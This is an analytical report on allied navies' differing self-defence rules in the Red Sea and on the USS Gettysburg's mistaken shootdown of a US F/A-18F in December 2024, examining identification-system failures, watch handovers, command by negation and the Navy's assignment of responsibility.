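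These findings are hard to weigh because the paper gives no sample size, response rate, breakdown by nationality or rank, or copy of the questions. It mentions statistical analysis but prints no figures for any of the comparisons. The paper thanks the officers who "kindly agreed to participate", so they were volunteers and may differ from those who declined. For example, an officer who felt that his capital had restricted him too tightly might be keener to talk than one who had no complaints. The paper acknowledges that representative data are difficult to obtain from navies in a conflict.

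The paper also has internal problems. It includes Spanish crews in its comparison but notes that Spain chose not to take part in Aspides. Those crews may have served in Atalanta, the EU's anti-piracy operation, where captains would have had different orders and usually more time. The introduction separates Prosperity Guardian from the strikes on Yemen, but the results treat the strikes as part of it. At one point the paper describes the American system as having "more centralized authorization", after reporting that American crews felt their system was less centralised.

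The finding about Italy also needs careful reading, because officers cannot get confirmation from Rome in eight seconds. If Italian officers did rely on it, they probably meant decisions about slower or more distant targets, or permission they had obtained before the attack. The survey does not separate these cases from immediate self-defence, which is the most important distinction here.

### Whose law applied

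Warships from different countries could be legally free to fire at different moments on the same drone approaching a tanker. Commander Paradis, the Eisenhower strike group's lawyer, writes mainly about disagreements among the American services in her Lieber Institute article, but her account suggests there was little preparation for disagreements among allies. She writes that NATO's main joint doctrine acknowledges the role of law only briefly, and that her own training before the deployment included a very short module on working with NATO. If American officers disagreed about when an attack was imminent while following a single set of standing rules, officers following different national rules had more reason to disagree.

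The American, EU and German texts differ on how close an attack must be. Under the American rules, an imminent threat need not be immediate. The EU decision covers attacks that are imminent or under way. The German motion refers to self-defence against a *gegenwärtig* (present) unlawful attack, which in German law includes one that is just about to begin. If a drone were flying towards a Greek tanker at 200 km/h, it would be half an hour away at 100 km. An American captain with permission to protect the tanker might already see hostile intent, while a German captain might have to wait. At 5 km, with 90 seconds left, both could fire. The difference in wording hardly matters for a cruise missile that appears 29 km away.

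Such differences seem to have affected combined operations. French and Italian officers told Simoneau-Byrne and colleagues that they had hesitated when operating with US forces because the two sides interpreted their rules differently. A captain in that position has to identify a drone and also judge whether the neighbouring ship will fire at it.

Still, stricter mandates did not always make captains more cautious. Hessen had a defensive EU mandate and a German motion that referred to a present attack, yet it fired at an unidentified drone that was passing by. Pistorius said this was consistent with the rules of engagement. If he was right, those rules let a captain treat a drone as an attacker because it was unidentified.

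## How did USS Gettysburg come to shoot down a US fighter?

USS Gettysburg shot down a two-seat F/A-18F Super Hornet because its crew mistook the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. At about 02:25 on 22 December 2024, three American jets were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. Gettysburg destroyed the first, fired at the second about a minute later and missed, and targeted the third without firing. The systems meant to identify the jets as friendly were unreliable, a new watch had just taken over, and people on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

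Most of what is known comes from a 152-page investigation that the Navy released on 4 December 2025. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, the commander of Carrier Strike Group 2, oversaw it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the fullest chronology drawn from it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), the Navy redacted this report more heavily than the three others it released that day on accidents during Truman's deployment. The public record covers the weeks and hours before the shootdown in fair detail, but includes much less about the last minute in Gettysburg's combat information center.

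### Seven days out of 45

Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was also the Truman group's air and missile defence commander, but he and his crew had little practice at running the group's air defence with the carrier nearby. Air Force Times reports that Truman and Gettysburg spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. The cruiser operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown.

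Sources disagree about when the ships reached the Red Sea. Air Force Times reports that Truman arrived ten days before the shootdown and Gettysburg four days after Truman, on 18 December, but those figures are inconsistent. Four days before 18 December is 14 December, about a week before the shootdown, which is also when Janes says the group arrived. The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024) dates Truman's passage through the Suez Canal to 15 December and includes a Navy photograph of Gettysburg in the Mediterranean that day. Truman therefore probably arrived on 14 or 15 December and Gettysburg on the 18th. If the days from 18 to 21 December count as time together, they make up four of the seven days.

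The group had also missed most of its main joint training before it left home. The Navy cut a planned ten-day "group sail", in which all the ships and aircraft train together, to two days because it was short of oilers (refuelling ships) on the US East Coast. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports this from the investigation. A strike group official told investigators that the ships worked down a list of exercises and had no time to try a different method when something went wrong.

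According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that the lost training made it harder for Gettysburg and the carrier's air wing to work together. After watching the same air wing land for weeks, a crew knows how its tankers come and go and which radio calls its pilots tend to miss. Gettysburg's crew had only a few days to learn this, and the Houthis were already attacking.

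### The evening of 21 December

Air Force Times gives the missile launch times in Zulu, the military name for Greenwich time, and appears to do the same for the rest of the night. Gettysburg fired at 23:25 and 23:26 Zulu on 21 December, which was 02:25 and 02:26 on the 22nd in Yemen and Saudi Arabia. Egypt and Sudan, across the Red Sea, were an hour behind, which may explain why TWZ puts the shootdown "shortly before 2 a.m. local time". A Navy official's early estimate of around 3 a.m. was probably rounded. The times below are in Yemeni time.

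The confusion began before any aircraft took off. The carrier's air wing prepared a briefing on how the group would defend itself that night, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it, and some units involved never received it. Gettysburg took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen. The Aviationist reports that members of its watch did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond.

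A return plan typically tells pilots which routes, heights and speeds to use on the way home, so that ships can recognise them by how they fly even if their electronic identification fails. A watch team that doesn't know the plan can't make that check.

Aircraft took off at about 20:00 to strike a missile store and a command post in Sanaa. Janes reports that this was the group's first strike on the Houthis. About an hour after takeoff, the Link 16 data network went down, and it came back just after midnight. That was more than two hours before the shootdown, so the long outage can't by itself explain why the jets had no friendly label at 02:25. But investigators also found that the network had been unreliable on Gettysburg for weeks and had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours.

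The Houthis responded sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and that there were reports of more drones in the air. Central Command's statement mentioned only one cruise missile. Either way, the crew had good reason to expect cruise missiles that night.

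To deal with the attack, the group reassigned some of the strike jets to defensive patrols. Hodges told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to express concern. The change made it harder to keep count of friendly aircraft, because the watch had to follow jets that changed missions, landed for fuel and took off again, rather than a strike force that left and came back as planned.

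### The last three jets

News reports disagree about what the lost jet had been doing. Fortune (2024), citing Central Command on the day of the shootdown, said it had just taken off from Truman. Task & Purpose and The Washington Times (2025) describe it as returning from strikes on Yemen. The Navy's Atlantic air command told TWZ it was on a refuelling mission. A defence official quoted in Washington Examiner's *Investigation underway after US accidentally shoots down US fighter jet* (2024) said it had returned from a first mission and taken off again to support the air defence. The last two statements are compatible, because a Super Hornet can carry extra fuel and a hose to refuel other fighters. The jet was almost certainly serving as a tanker for the defensive patrols.

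An account attributed to the jet's pilot, which leaked online within days, could explain all these descriptions. In it, the tanker first refuelled the aircraft going to Yemen. It landed for more fuel, took off to support the patrols, then landed again and waited on deck while the strike force returned. After taking off a third time, its crew joined two patrol jets pursuing drones, refuelled both, and received clearance to return with them. The Navy had not confirmed the account when The Aviationist summarised it. Air Force Times, which reprinted the pilot's description of his ejection, reports that investigators later verified social media posts about the incident.

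If the pilot's sequence is right, the strike force had already landed when the tanker took off for the last time. Someone on Gettysburg counting strike jets could have correctly concluded that they were all back and still missed the three aircraft in the air. No public account explains how the belief that everyone had landed arose, or whether Hodges shared it. He knew that some strike jets had been reassigned, because he had complained about it. During the recovery some radio messages went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information.

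A second leaked account, apparently from a patrol pilot, describes the approach. The three jets lined up five miles apart with the tanker in front, and Gettysburg was ten miles behind Truman. The tanker's pilot recalled an instruction to stay 15 miles away from the cruiser and the destroyers. If these distances are roughly right, any jet landing on the carrier had to fly closer to Gettysburg than the instruction allowed. However, the distances come from memory and may be wrong, or the instruction may have covered only the first part of the descent.

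Meanwhile, the watch in Gettysburg's combat information center was changing over. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning, and the new operators didn't know, according to The Washington Times. TWZ adds that the crew had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

The ship was also landing its helicopter. The cruiser's main air search radar, the SPY-1, transmits powerfully enough to harm a nearby helicopter, so the crew reduces its coverage during a landing. Coverage stayed reduced until shortly before Gettysburg fired. The returning jets appeared as "unknown" on the new watch's screens, and the team came to believe they were cruise missiles.

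### Two missiles in about a minute

The tanker's crew saw the first missile leave Gettysburg and assumed it was aimed at a drone they had been looking for themselves. The missile, an SM-2, climbed, reached the top of its path and turned towards them. According to the leaked account, the pilot remembered lectures from instructors at Topgun, the Navy's fighter weapons school, and recognised that the missile was correcting its course to point straight at the jet.

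The pilot asked the weapon systems officer, who sits behind him, whether he was seeing this, and the officer said he was watching it. The pilot asked if the officer wanted to get out. One of them pulled the ejection handle without calling "eject" first. In the account that investigators reprinted, the pilot called the ejection "the most violent 5 seconds of anything I've ever experienced". He looked up, saw that his parachute had opened, and heard a loud pop, which he took to be the missile exploding.

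The tanker's crew had very little time. The second pilot said the jets were 20 miles from the carrier when Gettysburg fired. The cruiser was ten miles from the carrier, so the tanker was between 10 and 30 miles from the cruiser, depending on its direction. If the missile averaged 1 km per second, an illustrative figure, it would have covered that distance in 20 to 55 seconds. The crew spent part of that time thinking it was meant for something else. The second pilot estimated that they ejected three seconds before it hit. Rescuers recovered both, one with minor injuries.

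The crew of the second jet had refuelled from the tanker shortly before. They saw the explosion, then saw another missile leave the cruiser and turn towards them. They made several mayday calls. According to the leaked account, they had no countermeasures ready because they had already made the aircraft's weapons systems safe for landing. The pilot lit the afterburners for more thrust and began evasive manoeuvres.

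The missile kept following. The pilot thought they needed to eject but, with a hand already on the handle, told the weapon systems officer to "give it one more second". Then they saw the missile's motor burn out. A missile without thrust loses speed whenever it turns, which makes a manoeuvring target harder to hit. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths (roughly 18 to 37 metres) behind them. The jet shook, and the missile exploded in the water.

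The crew's description suggests that the second missile ran out of fuel and missed, although The Washington Times writes that it "deactivated before impact", which could imply that somebody switched it off. In the leaked account, the missile passed within 100 feet on the left rather than behind, a small difference for a brief sighting at night. Both crews had good reason to think they were about to die, and investigators concluded that the second crew would also have been justified in ejecting.

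Business Insider reports that a Navy helicopter commander who saw the missile pass overhead told investigators there had been no warning of the shot. The third aircraft was probably the other patrol jet, since three aircraft were approaching together. Public accounts report that Gettysburg targeted it but do not describe how close the crew came to firing. The strike group's staff did not order the cruiser to stop until almost five minutes after the first report that it was engaging.

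### Why no friendly label reached the crew

Gettysburg had five electronic ways to identify the jets as American. The table compares Navy investigators' findings on each with an account by Kevin Eyer, a retired cruiser captain. Eyer published his account in Station HYPO in February 2025, before the Navy released its report, and did not name his sources.

| Source of identity | How it should have worked | Investigators' findings | Eyer's account |
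|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | The jet answers a coded question | Intermittent failures, unknown to the new watch | Some answers got stuck in the ship's computer, but an operator received a valid one earlier |
| Link 16 | The jet broadcasts its own position and identity | Repeated outages and a fault involving these broadcasts | Broadcasts also got stuck; the jet was reportedly not transmitting |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Ships and aircraft merge their radar data | IFF answers did not match its tracks | It was not working, and the ship had not reported the failure |
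| E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's radar aircraft | It tracks jets from above | Its radar malfunctioned | He asks why the tanker's pilot was not talking to its crew |
| Electronic signals | The ship recognises the jet's own radar | None made public | An operator recognised the jet, but his report got stuck |

IFF seems to have caused the most trouble. Gettysburg's watchstanders told investigators that the display could be stale, that Mode 5 replies sometimes did not appear, and that replies did not always attach to the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability. These faults were intermittent, which is in one respect more dangerous than a complete breakdown, because a crew that sees most friendly jets labelled correctly has little reason to suspect the system when one stays unlabelled. An unnamed Navy officer told reporters, including one from TWZ, that the Navy later found the underlying problem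 on other types of ship too.

The Link 16 fault involved messages called Precise Participant Location and Identification, in which every aircraft on the network automatically reports its identity and position. A ship can be connected to the network and still fail to process these messages. When Link 16 returned after midnight, Gettysburg's crew could therefore reasonably have expected friendly jets to reappear on their screens.

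Reports by TWZ and Business Insider don't establish whether Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) was completely out of action at 02:25, as Eyer claims. TWZ quotes a list of the ship's deficient systems that includes "CDEC", probably a misprint for CEC. Business Insider reports that early in the deployment the Navy found "significant degradation" in the cruiser's core system for working with other units, which affected identification, shared tracking and the coordination of weapons, but it doesn't name the system.

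The Hawkeye could have covered the gap while Gettysburg's radar was restricted for the helicopter, because it flies high enough to detect aircraft far beyond a ship's horizon and shares what it finds over the networks. But the Hawkeye's radar was faulty that night, and the networks were unreliable.

The passages quoted from the full investigation show that faulty equipment mattered a good deal, but the Navy's own summary doesn't mention it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to a lack of joint training, cohesion across the strike group and "forceful backup", the crew's duty to speak up and persist when a decision looks wrong. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, but a few paragraphs later it lists failures of the IFF system and the Hawkeye's radar.

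### What Eyer adds

Eyer gives the only public explanation of how the crew could have identified the jet and then lost the identification. He writes that at least one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from it. The ship then prepared for its helicopter and shut down part of the radar. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody labelled it a "Vampire", the code word for an incoming hostile missile.

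If Eyer is right, the jet's identification was probably lost along with its track. A combat system attaches an identity to a track, not to the aircraft. When the radar stops detecting an aircraft, the system eventually drops its track, and if the aircraft reappears, the system may start a new track with no identity. The operator who had seen the valid answer would then have had to recognise that the new track was the same jet and tell somebody. Eyer asks why the operator didn't, but has no explanation.

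Eyer describes a similar failure with the jet's radar signals. An operator monitoring these signals identified the aircraft but reported it by pressing a button instead of aloud, and the report never got through the computer. According to Eyer, Naval Sea Systems Command had known about this problem since 2021.

He writes that Link 16 position reports, like IFF answers, could get stuck in the ship's command and decision computer, and he blames a program that the Navy rushed into service. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that Gettysburg was the first cruiser in its class to complete a modernisation that included major air defence upgrades. Old equipment is therefore not an obvious explanation for the faults.

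The official findings support part of this account. Investigators confirmed problems with IFF and with the Link 16 position reports, and Navy officials acknowledged faults in the Aegis software. Nobody has publicly confirmed the valid Mode 5 answer or the report that got stuck after the operator pressed the button. Both would fit the investigators' finding, reported in The Washington Times, that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets to be friendly, but other evidence could also explain that finding.

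Eyer's account also has problems. He writes that position reports got stuck in Gettysburg's computer and that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16. Either would explain why no position report appeared, but if the jet wasn't transmitting, there was no report from it to get stuck. He also calls the engagement "inevitable" after describing two operators who might have prevented it by speaking up. Investigators judged it preventable, which fits his evidence better.

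Eyer is harsher than the Navy about training. He writes that Gettysburg completed everything required before deployment, but at a standard the Navy would have failed in the 2000s, and that its performance became a standing joke in the group that certified it. He thinks the Navy sent the ship anyway because it had too few cruisers and carriers to meet demand. A senior Navy official told reporters that fleet commanders certify ships only when they are manned, trained and equipped for the task. Investigators found that watchstanders on Gettysburg and across the strike group were not proficient enough. That supports Eyer's view of the crew's performance, but it doesn't show that the people who certified the ship knew about the problem.

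### From "unknown" to "missile"

A missing friendly label is evidence that an object is a missile, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how many friendly aircraft are in the air and whether the identification systems work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten friendly jets approach the ship for every enemy missile, and that IFF, Link 16 and Cooperative Engagement Capability each fail to label a friendly jet 5 per cent of the time. An object then approaches that none of the three systems has labelled as friendly.

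- If the three systems fail independently, all three miss the same jet only once in 8,000 times. The object is about 800 times more likely to be a missile than a jet.
- If a single shared fault stops all three from working 5 per cent of the time, the object is only twice as likely to be a missile.
- If all three systems are out of action, the missing labels mean nothing, and the object is ten times more likely to be a jet.

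The screen would look the same in all three cases. Investigators found that an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working properly contributed to the error. A crew that believed this would reason as in the first case, even though its situation was closer to the second or third.

The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed made this worse. If the crew expects one friendly jet for every ten missiles, rather than ten jets for every missile, an approaching object seems ten times more likely to be a missile than a jet, even with all three systems out of action. So the crew could have known about every fault in its equipment and still drawn the wrong conclusion if it didn't also know that three jets were still in the air.

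The way the jets appeared on radar may also have suggested an attack. A sea-skimming missile comes over the radar horizon suddenly, about 29 km from the ship and already heading for it. Jets that the radar had lost during the helicopter landing could have reappeared just as suddenly at a similar distance. They were also flying one behind another towards the carrier. At 250 knots, a plausible speed for that stage of an approach, jets five miles apart pass the same point 72 seconds apart. A crew that had already taken the first jet for a missile could have taken the next two for the rest of the salvo.

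The aircraft's speed and height should have made the crew doubt this. A Super Hornet 20 miles from its carrier would normally be flying at about half the speed of a Houthi cruise missile and many hundreds of metres higher. No public account gives the speeds and heights shown on Gettysburg's screens, so it isn't clear whether the radar measured them wrongly after the interruption or the watch failed to notice that they didn't fit a missile.

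The watch may not have been in a good state to notice. Investigators thought fatigue could have contributed, and that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the sailors' ability to understand what was happening. Business Insider reports some confusion on board over whether the Houthi attack had ended. Breaking Defense adds that people up and down the chain of command relied too heavily on information from the ship's technology.

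Hodges depended on that watch for most of what he knew. Investigators wrote that he had "low situational awareness", a poor grasp of what was happening around the ship, and that his team could not help him regain it. They described him as constrained by earlier decisions, some outside his control, but still judged his decision to fire wrong. They also found that watchstanders across the strike group had the information and the time to prevent it.

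## Why did nobody stop Gettysburg from firing?

Several people had reason to think the jets were friendly, but none of them got the message to Gettysburg's captain before he fired. The officers who could have ordered the cruiser to stop did not do so in time. The strike group's battle watch captain, the staff officer who follows the fight for the admiral, gave no such order for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Gettysburg launched both missiles at the start of that period, about a minute apart. A prompt order could probably have saved the second jet, but saving the first almost certainly required someone to speak up before the launch.

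The Navy removed names and many conclusions from the investigation it released. Some of the people described here appear only in the article that Kevin Eyer, the retired cruiser captain, wrote before the investigation was public.

### In the cruiser's combat information center

The operators coming on watch did not know that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty. A short warning from the sailors going off watch would have given them a reason to distrust a missing friendly label before anyone had to make a decision in seconds. It isn't clear whether the outgoing operators forgot to mention the fault or hadn't noticed that the system was failing that night.

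Eyer writes in Station HYPO that two operators had identified the jet correctly. Both could have spoken to the captain or the tactical action officer over the ship's internal voice circuits. The one who had received a valid IFF reply may already have left his console because the watch was changing, or he may not have realised that the "missile" on the screen was the same aircraft.

The other operator, who recognised the jet's radar signals but reported them only by pressing a button, may also have made that report some time before the shot. Cohen (2025), in *'Nightmare Fuel'*, relays a reconstruction by Ward Carroll, a former naval aviator, in which the jets turned off their tactical radars before landing. If so, the operator must have picked up the signals earlier in the approach. The operator would then have had more time to tell someone aloud, but the watch would also have had more time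 to lose the connection between the report and the track.

Much less is public about the tactical action officer, who led the watch and was well placed to question the captain's decision. No public account reveals what this officer knew, whether they had just come on duty, or whether they also mistook the jets for missiles. A Navy officer told reporters that key crew members "failed to execute" steps that would have prevented the shots, but did not say which crew members or which steps.

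### On the carrier

The jets were lining up to land on Truman, so the carrier's landing controllers presumably knew about them. Eyer writes that some people on the carrier knew all along that the aircraft Gettysburg hit was friendly. He asks how the rest of the force could lose track of the aircraft's identity during the approach, even if the pilot had switched to the landing frequency.

The controllers may not have known the cruiser was about to fire. They would have been talking to pilots on one circuit while the ships discussed air threats on another. A unit with the call sign Red Crown, which identifies and tracks all aircraft expected in the area, should have helped to connect the two. Eyer asks why the pilot was not talking to Red Crown, but does not say which ship or team was acting as Red Crown.

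According to Eyer, at least one person on the carrier tried to warn the cruiser by announcing on the air defence radio circuit that the jet was a friend. That was a sensible circuit to use, because Gettysburg ran the group's air defence. But she did not persist, and was not forceful enough to be heard over the noise in the last moments. Eyer does not give her exact words. If she said only that "the jet" was friendly, a watch following several tracks might not have known which one she meant.

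The official findings partly support him. TWZ reports from the investigation that people called for a cease-fire and that these calls were "ignored or unheard". If the watch heard them, somebody thought the calls were mistaken or failed to act on them; otherwise, the problem was the circuit or the watch's attention. The public account does not establish which happened or identify the callers.

At 02:25 Yemeni time, the minute of the first launch, the strike group's lawyer saw "blue tracks" where the group had previously identified an enemy cruise missile, Air Force Times reports. Blue usually marks friendly forces, so the correct identity had apparently reached at least one staff screen. Then someone said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. In the following minutes, people passed on word of a possible friendly fire incident, but nobody gave an order to stop firing. It is not publicly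 known whether the lawyer warned the battle watch captain at once.

### The battle watch captain and the admiral

The battle watch captain knew from the first report, at 02:25, that Gettysburg was engaging something. Investigators found that for almost five minutes he "did not negate an engagement" or order the ship to break off, hold fire or cease fire. They may have explained why, but not in the released passages.

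He had some reason to hesitate at first. The Houthis had attacked earlier that night, and Gettysburg was the ship in charge of air defence. If he had stopped it from firing at a real cruise missile, that missile might have hit the carrier. But a cruise missile that appears 29 km away arrives in less than two minutes. By the third minute, the object Gettysburg had first reported would have hit something, missed or been destroyed, so fear of that missile can't explain the rest of the delay, although he may have expected more missiles.

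The investigation found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the second jet, Task & Purpose reported. Bradley Martin, the retired surface warfare officer, told the outlet that superiors must override an order that could be wrong or dangerous. The public record does not show what the admiral knew in that minute or whether he was following the fight himself. The battle watch captain acts for the admiral, so investigators may have been criticising one failure at two levels of command.

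### What a faster order could have done

Who could have saved each jet depends on how long the missiles were in the air. Carroll's reconstruction in Cohen allows about three seconds for the first crew to decide to eject and ten more before the missile hit. This seems too short, because the crew watched the missile climb and change course, and talked about it, before ejecting. The distances in the pilots' leaked accounts suggest a flight of 20 to 55 seconds. The table uses the full range and assumes that Gettysburg launched the second missile 60 seconds after the first.

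| When Gettysburg receives and obeys the warning or order | First jet | Second jet |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first launch | Saved | Saved, if the warning covers all three aircraft |
| While the first missile is in flight (13 to 55 seconds) | Saved only if the crew can make the missile miss | Saved |
| After the first missile hits, but before the second launch | Lost | Saved |
| While the second missile is in flight | Lost | Saved if the crew can make the missile miss; otherwise depends on the pilot and luck |
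| Almost five minutes after the first report | Lost | No effect, because the missile has already missed |

A crew can sometimes stop a missile it has already launched. In American air defence, "hold fire" means that the ship must stop firing and also try to stop missiles in flight from reaching their targets. Most versions of the SM-2 need the ship to illuminate the target with radar at the end of the missile's flight, so switching off that radar would probably make the missile miss. But somebody would first have to recognise the mistake, and there was very little time to do that with the first missile.

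The staff had a better chance of protecting the second jet. Suppose they needed 20 seconds to notice and understand the blue track and ten to give the order, and Gettysburg needed 15 to hear and obey. The cruiser would then have stopped 45 seconds after the first launch, 15 seconds before the second. Air Force Times writes that commanders saw the disaster coming too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. That was probably true for the first jet, but the code word could still have helped the second if someone had used it immediately.

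The aircrews' own warnings may have come too late to stop Gettysburg from firing. The second crew made several mayday calls after they saw a missile coming towards them. If the call "Stop shooting at us" also came from them, it probably followed the second launch. If it came from another aircraft, Gettysburg may have had a few seconds to act on it.

The late order is also unlikely to explain why Gettysburg held fire on the third jet. With five miles between aircraft flying at 250 knots, that jet would have reached the same part of the approach a little over two minutes after the first. In almost five minutes it could have flown about 20 miles, roughly the distance the second pilot said remained to the carrier. Before the battle watch captain intervened, someone on the cruiser, whom the public accounts do not identify, probably decided not to fire, perhaps after hearing the aircrews.

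### What "forceful backup" required

Forceful backup means speaking up and persisting. Investigators wrote that watchstanders across the strike group failed to apply "formal forceful backup, as expected, trained on, and certified", according to Task & Purpose. They also criticised "ineffective communication and informality". By that standard, pressing a button or making a single radio call that nobody acknowledged was not enough.

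In his reconstruction, Carroll puts the jets at 250 knots and 1,200 feet. If Gettysburg's screens showed similar figures, an operator could have told the captain that the track was too slow and too high for a cruise missile, and repeated it until he answered.

Challenging a decision to fire is also risky when the target is real. Against a low-flying cruise missile, a crew might have time to fire three interceptors, and a 20-second argument before the first shot would leave time for only two. A junior sailor would have to weigh that risk against a doubt that might be mistaken, and would have to disagree with the captain to voice it.

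Telling crews to speak up more forcefully would have helped only those who already had doubts. Breaking Defense reports that people up and down the chain of command failed to spot warning signs or to voice concerns, and these failures need different remedies. The woman on the air defence circuit apparently knew the jet was friendly and needed to keep talking. An operator who saw "unknown" on the screen, trusted the IFF system and believed that every friendly aircraft had landed would have needed to know that the system was faulty before he had any reason to object.

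Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, thought his own headquarters could have provided better backup earlier. He wrote that, as fleet commander, he had not properly assessed the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have led to "a questioning attitude and more effective backup". He had days or weeks to ask questions, far longer than anyone on watch that night.

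### One officer in two posts

Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was also the air and missile defence commander for the whole group. When a destroyer reported that it was about to fire, he was the first officer outside that ship who could recognise a mistake and forbid the shot. Gettysburg's own shots lacked this first outside check because Hodges held both roles, with the same watch team and the same false belief about the jets.

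Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate air defence commander and the admiral's staff would each independently catch half of a ship's mistaken shots. A quarter of the mistakes would get past both, compared with half if only the staff were checking. The real difference may be smaller, because a commander on another ship could receive the same wrong identity over the network.

Hodges's watch also had two jobs. Martin told Task & Purpose that the cruiser's sailors would have manned the air defence stations for both the ship and the force, and that they lacked the necessary training and proficiency. So the group may not have had a separate, well-practised team checking Gettysburg's air picture.

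The arrangement may also have made outsiders less willing to object. A destroyer captain who thought Gettysburg was wrong would have had to contradict the officer directing him in air defence. The admiral's staff had the authority to overrule Hodges, but might reasonably have assumed that the crew responsible for the air picture understood it best. No public evidence shows what the other captains thought that night.

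### Did command by negation fail?

For command by negation to prevent a mistaken shot, the superior needs a better picture than the subordinate, a working circuit and enough time.

The strike group's staff had at least some more accurate information. The lawyer saw friendly tracks, and others on the carrier reportedly knew what the jet was. But that information was useful only if it reached the battle watch captain or the admiral, who had the authority to act, and there is no public record of when it did.

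At least one circuit was working, since the report of the engagement reached the staff and someone heard "Stop shooting at us". But the staff might not have been able to get an order through to Gettysburg quickly, as the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear other calls to cease fire. That possibility does not excuse the battle watch captain's delay, because investigators found that he did not give the order during that time.

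There was probably too little time to veto the first shot after the report came in, but perhaps enough to veto the second. A defender of command by negation could reply that it is meant to catch slow mistakes, such as a ship pursuing the wrong target or continuing to fire after an error, rather than a single shot. That is a good answer for the first shot but a less convincing one for the second, because by then the cruiser was repeating its mistake.

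A defender of command by negation could still blame the people rather than the method. It depends on both sides sharing the same understanding of the situation, and the staff and the cruiser's crew had trained together very little. Exercise data on how quickly a well-trained staff can stop a ship from firing would help settle this. If it usually takes 20 seconds, the Truman group performed badly at something that can work, but if it usually takes several minutes, a superior's veto offers little protection once missiles are flying.

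## Who was held responsible, and what did the Navy change?

Navy investigators put most of the blame for the shootdown on Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, but also found that people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy says it has disciplined those involved, though it won't name them or describe the discipline. Hodges handed over command in January 2025, apparently at the normal end of his tour. By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million fixing faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. None of the changes it has announced affects a captain's authority to open fire.

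### The finding against the captain

Investigators called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Task & Purpose, Breaking Defense, The Washington Times and Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* all quote this wording, while TWZ has "neither responsible nor prudent". TWZ probably miscopied a word, unless the investigation contains both versions. The difference matters a little because lawyers use "reasonable" when asking whether someone who fired in self-defence had good enough grounds to expect an attack, whereas "responsible" would make the phrase a vaguer criticism of Hodges as a commander.

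The investigators judged his decision by the "totality of information available" to him. Business Insider quotes the finding as referring to "the decisions to shoot", in the plural, so it seems to cover both missiles.

The investigators judged Hodges by what he should have concluded from the information he had or could have obtained. He would have passed a test based only on his beliefs, because he was right to fire if he thought a cruise missile was approaching. But that test would give captains a reason not to find out too much. Judging captains by the outcome would be unfair, because any captain who hit a friendly aircraft would be at fault, however strongly the evidence had pointed to a missile.

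The table shows how that standard applies to several facts that might have changed his mind. The last column is an inference, because the Navy blacked out many of the investigators' conclusions.

| Fact | Did Hodges know it? | Was it available to him? |
|---|---|---|
| Some strike jets had switched to defensive patrols | Yes, he had complained about it | Yes |
| The ship's IFF system kept failing | Not publicly known | Yes, because his own sailors had seen it fail |
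| Two of his operators had identified the jet, by Eyer's account | Apparently not | Yes, if the account is right |
| People on the carrier knew the jet was friendly | Apparently not | Arguably, because one of them reportedly said so on the air defence circuit |
| Engineers ashore knew of faults in the ship's software, by the same account | No | No |

A captain who may have 20 seconds to deal with a cruise missile can't question every operator first. The investigators' likely answer is in the longer passage that TWZ quotes. They took into account the poor condition of the ship's identification systems and the weak performance of its watch, and held that Hodges had been able to understand and mitigate both. If so, much of his mistake came before the night of the shootdown. He could, for instance, have made each outgoing watch report the state of the IFF system to the next one, and told his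 officers to check by voice with the carrier before treating an unknown track near its landing path as hostile.

Investigators accepted that decisions beyond his control had limited what he could do, and he presumably did not choose to cut the group's joint training to two days.

### Responsibility above the ship

Vice Admiral George Wikoff is the most senior officer known to have accepted some of the blame. He admitted in writing that he had not properly assessed the risks building up in the group. Air Force Times gives his title as commander of US Naval Forces Europe and Africa, but in December 2024 he commanded the Fifth Fleet, which covers the Red Sea, so he was signing off on an investigation into ships that had been under his own command. His admission is more credible because it was against his own interest, but it is fairly narrow. The published passage doesn't suggest that he would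 have kept Gettysburg out of the fight or given another ship the job of running the group's air defence.

In 2017, after two destroyers collided with merchant ships and 17 sailors died, the Navy removed the vice admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, to which both ships belonged. It has not announced the removal of a fleet commander over the Gettysburg incident, in which nobody died.

The responsibility of the officers who certified the strike group for deployment is harder to judge. Investigators wrote that watchstanders failed to provide forceful backup even though the Navy had trained and certified them in it. Gettysburg had left home on 23 September 2024, only three months before the shootdown. Either the certification standard was too low, as Eyer claims, or the crews' skills faded while the cruiser and the carrier were mostly apart.

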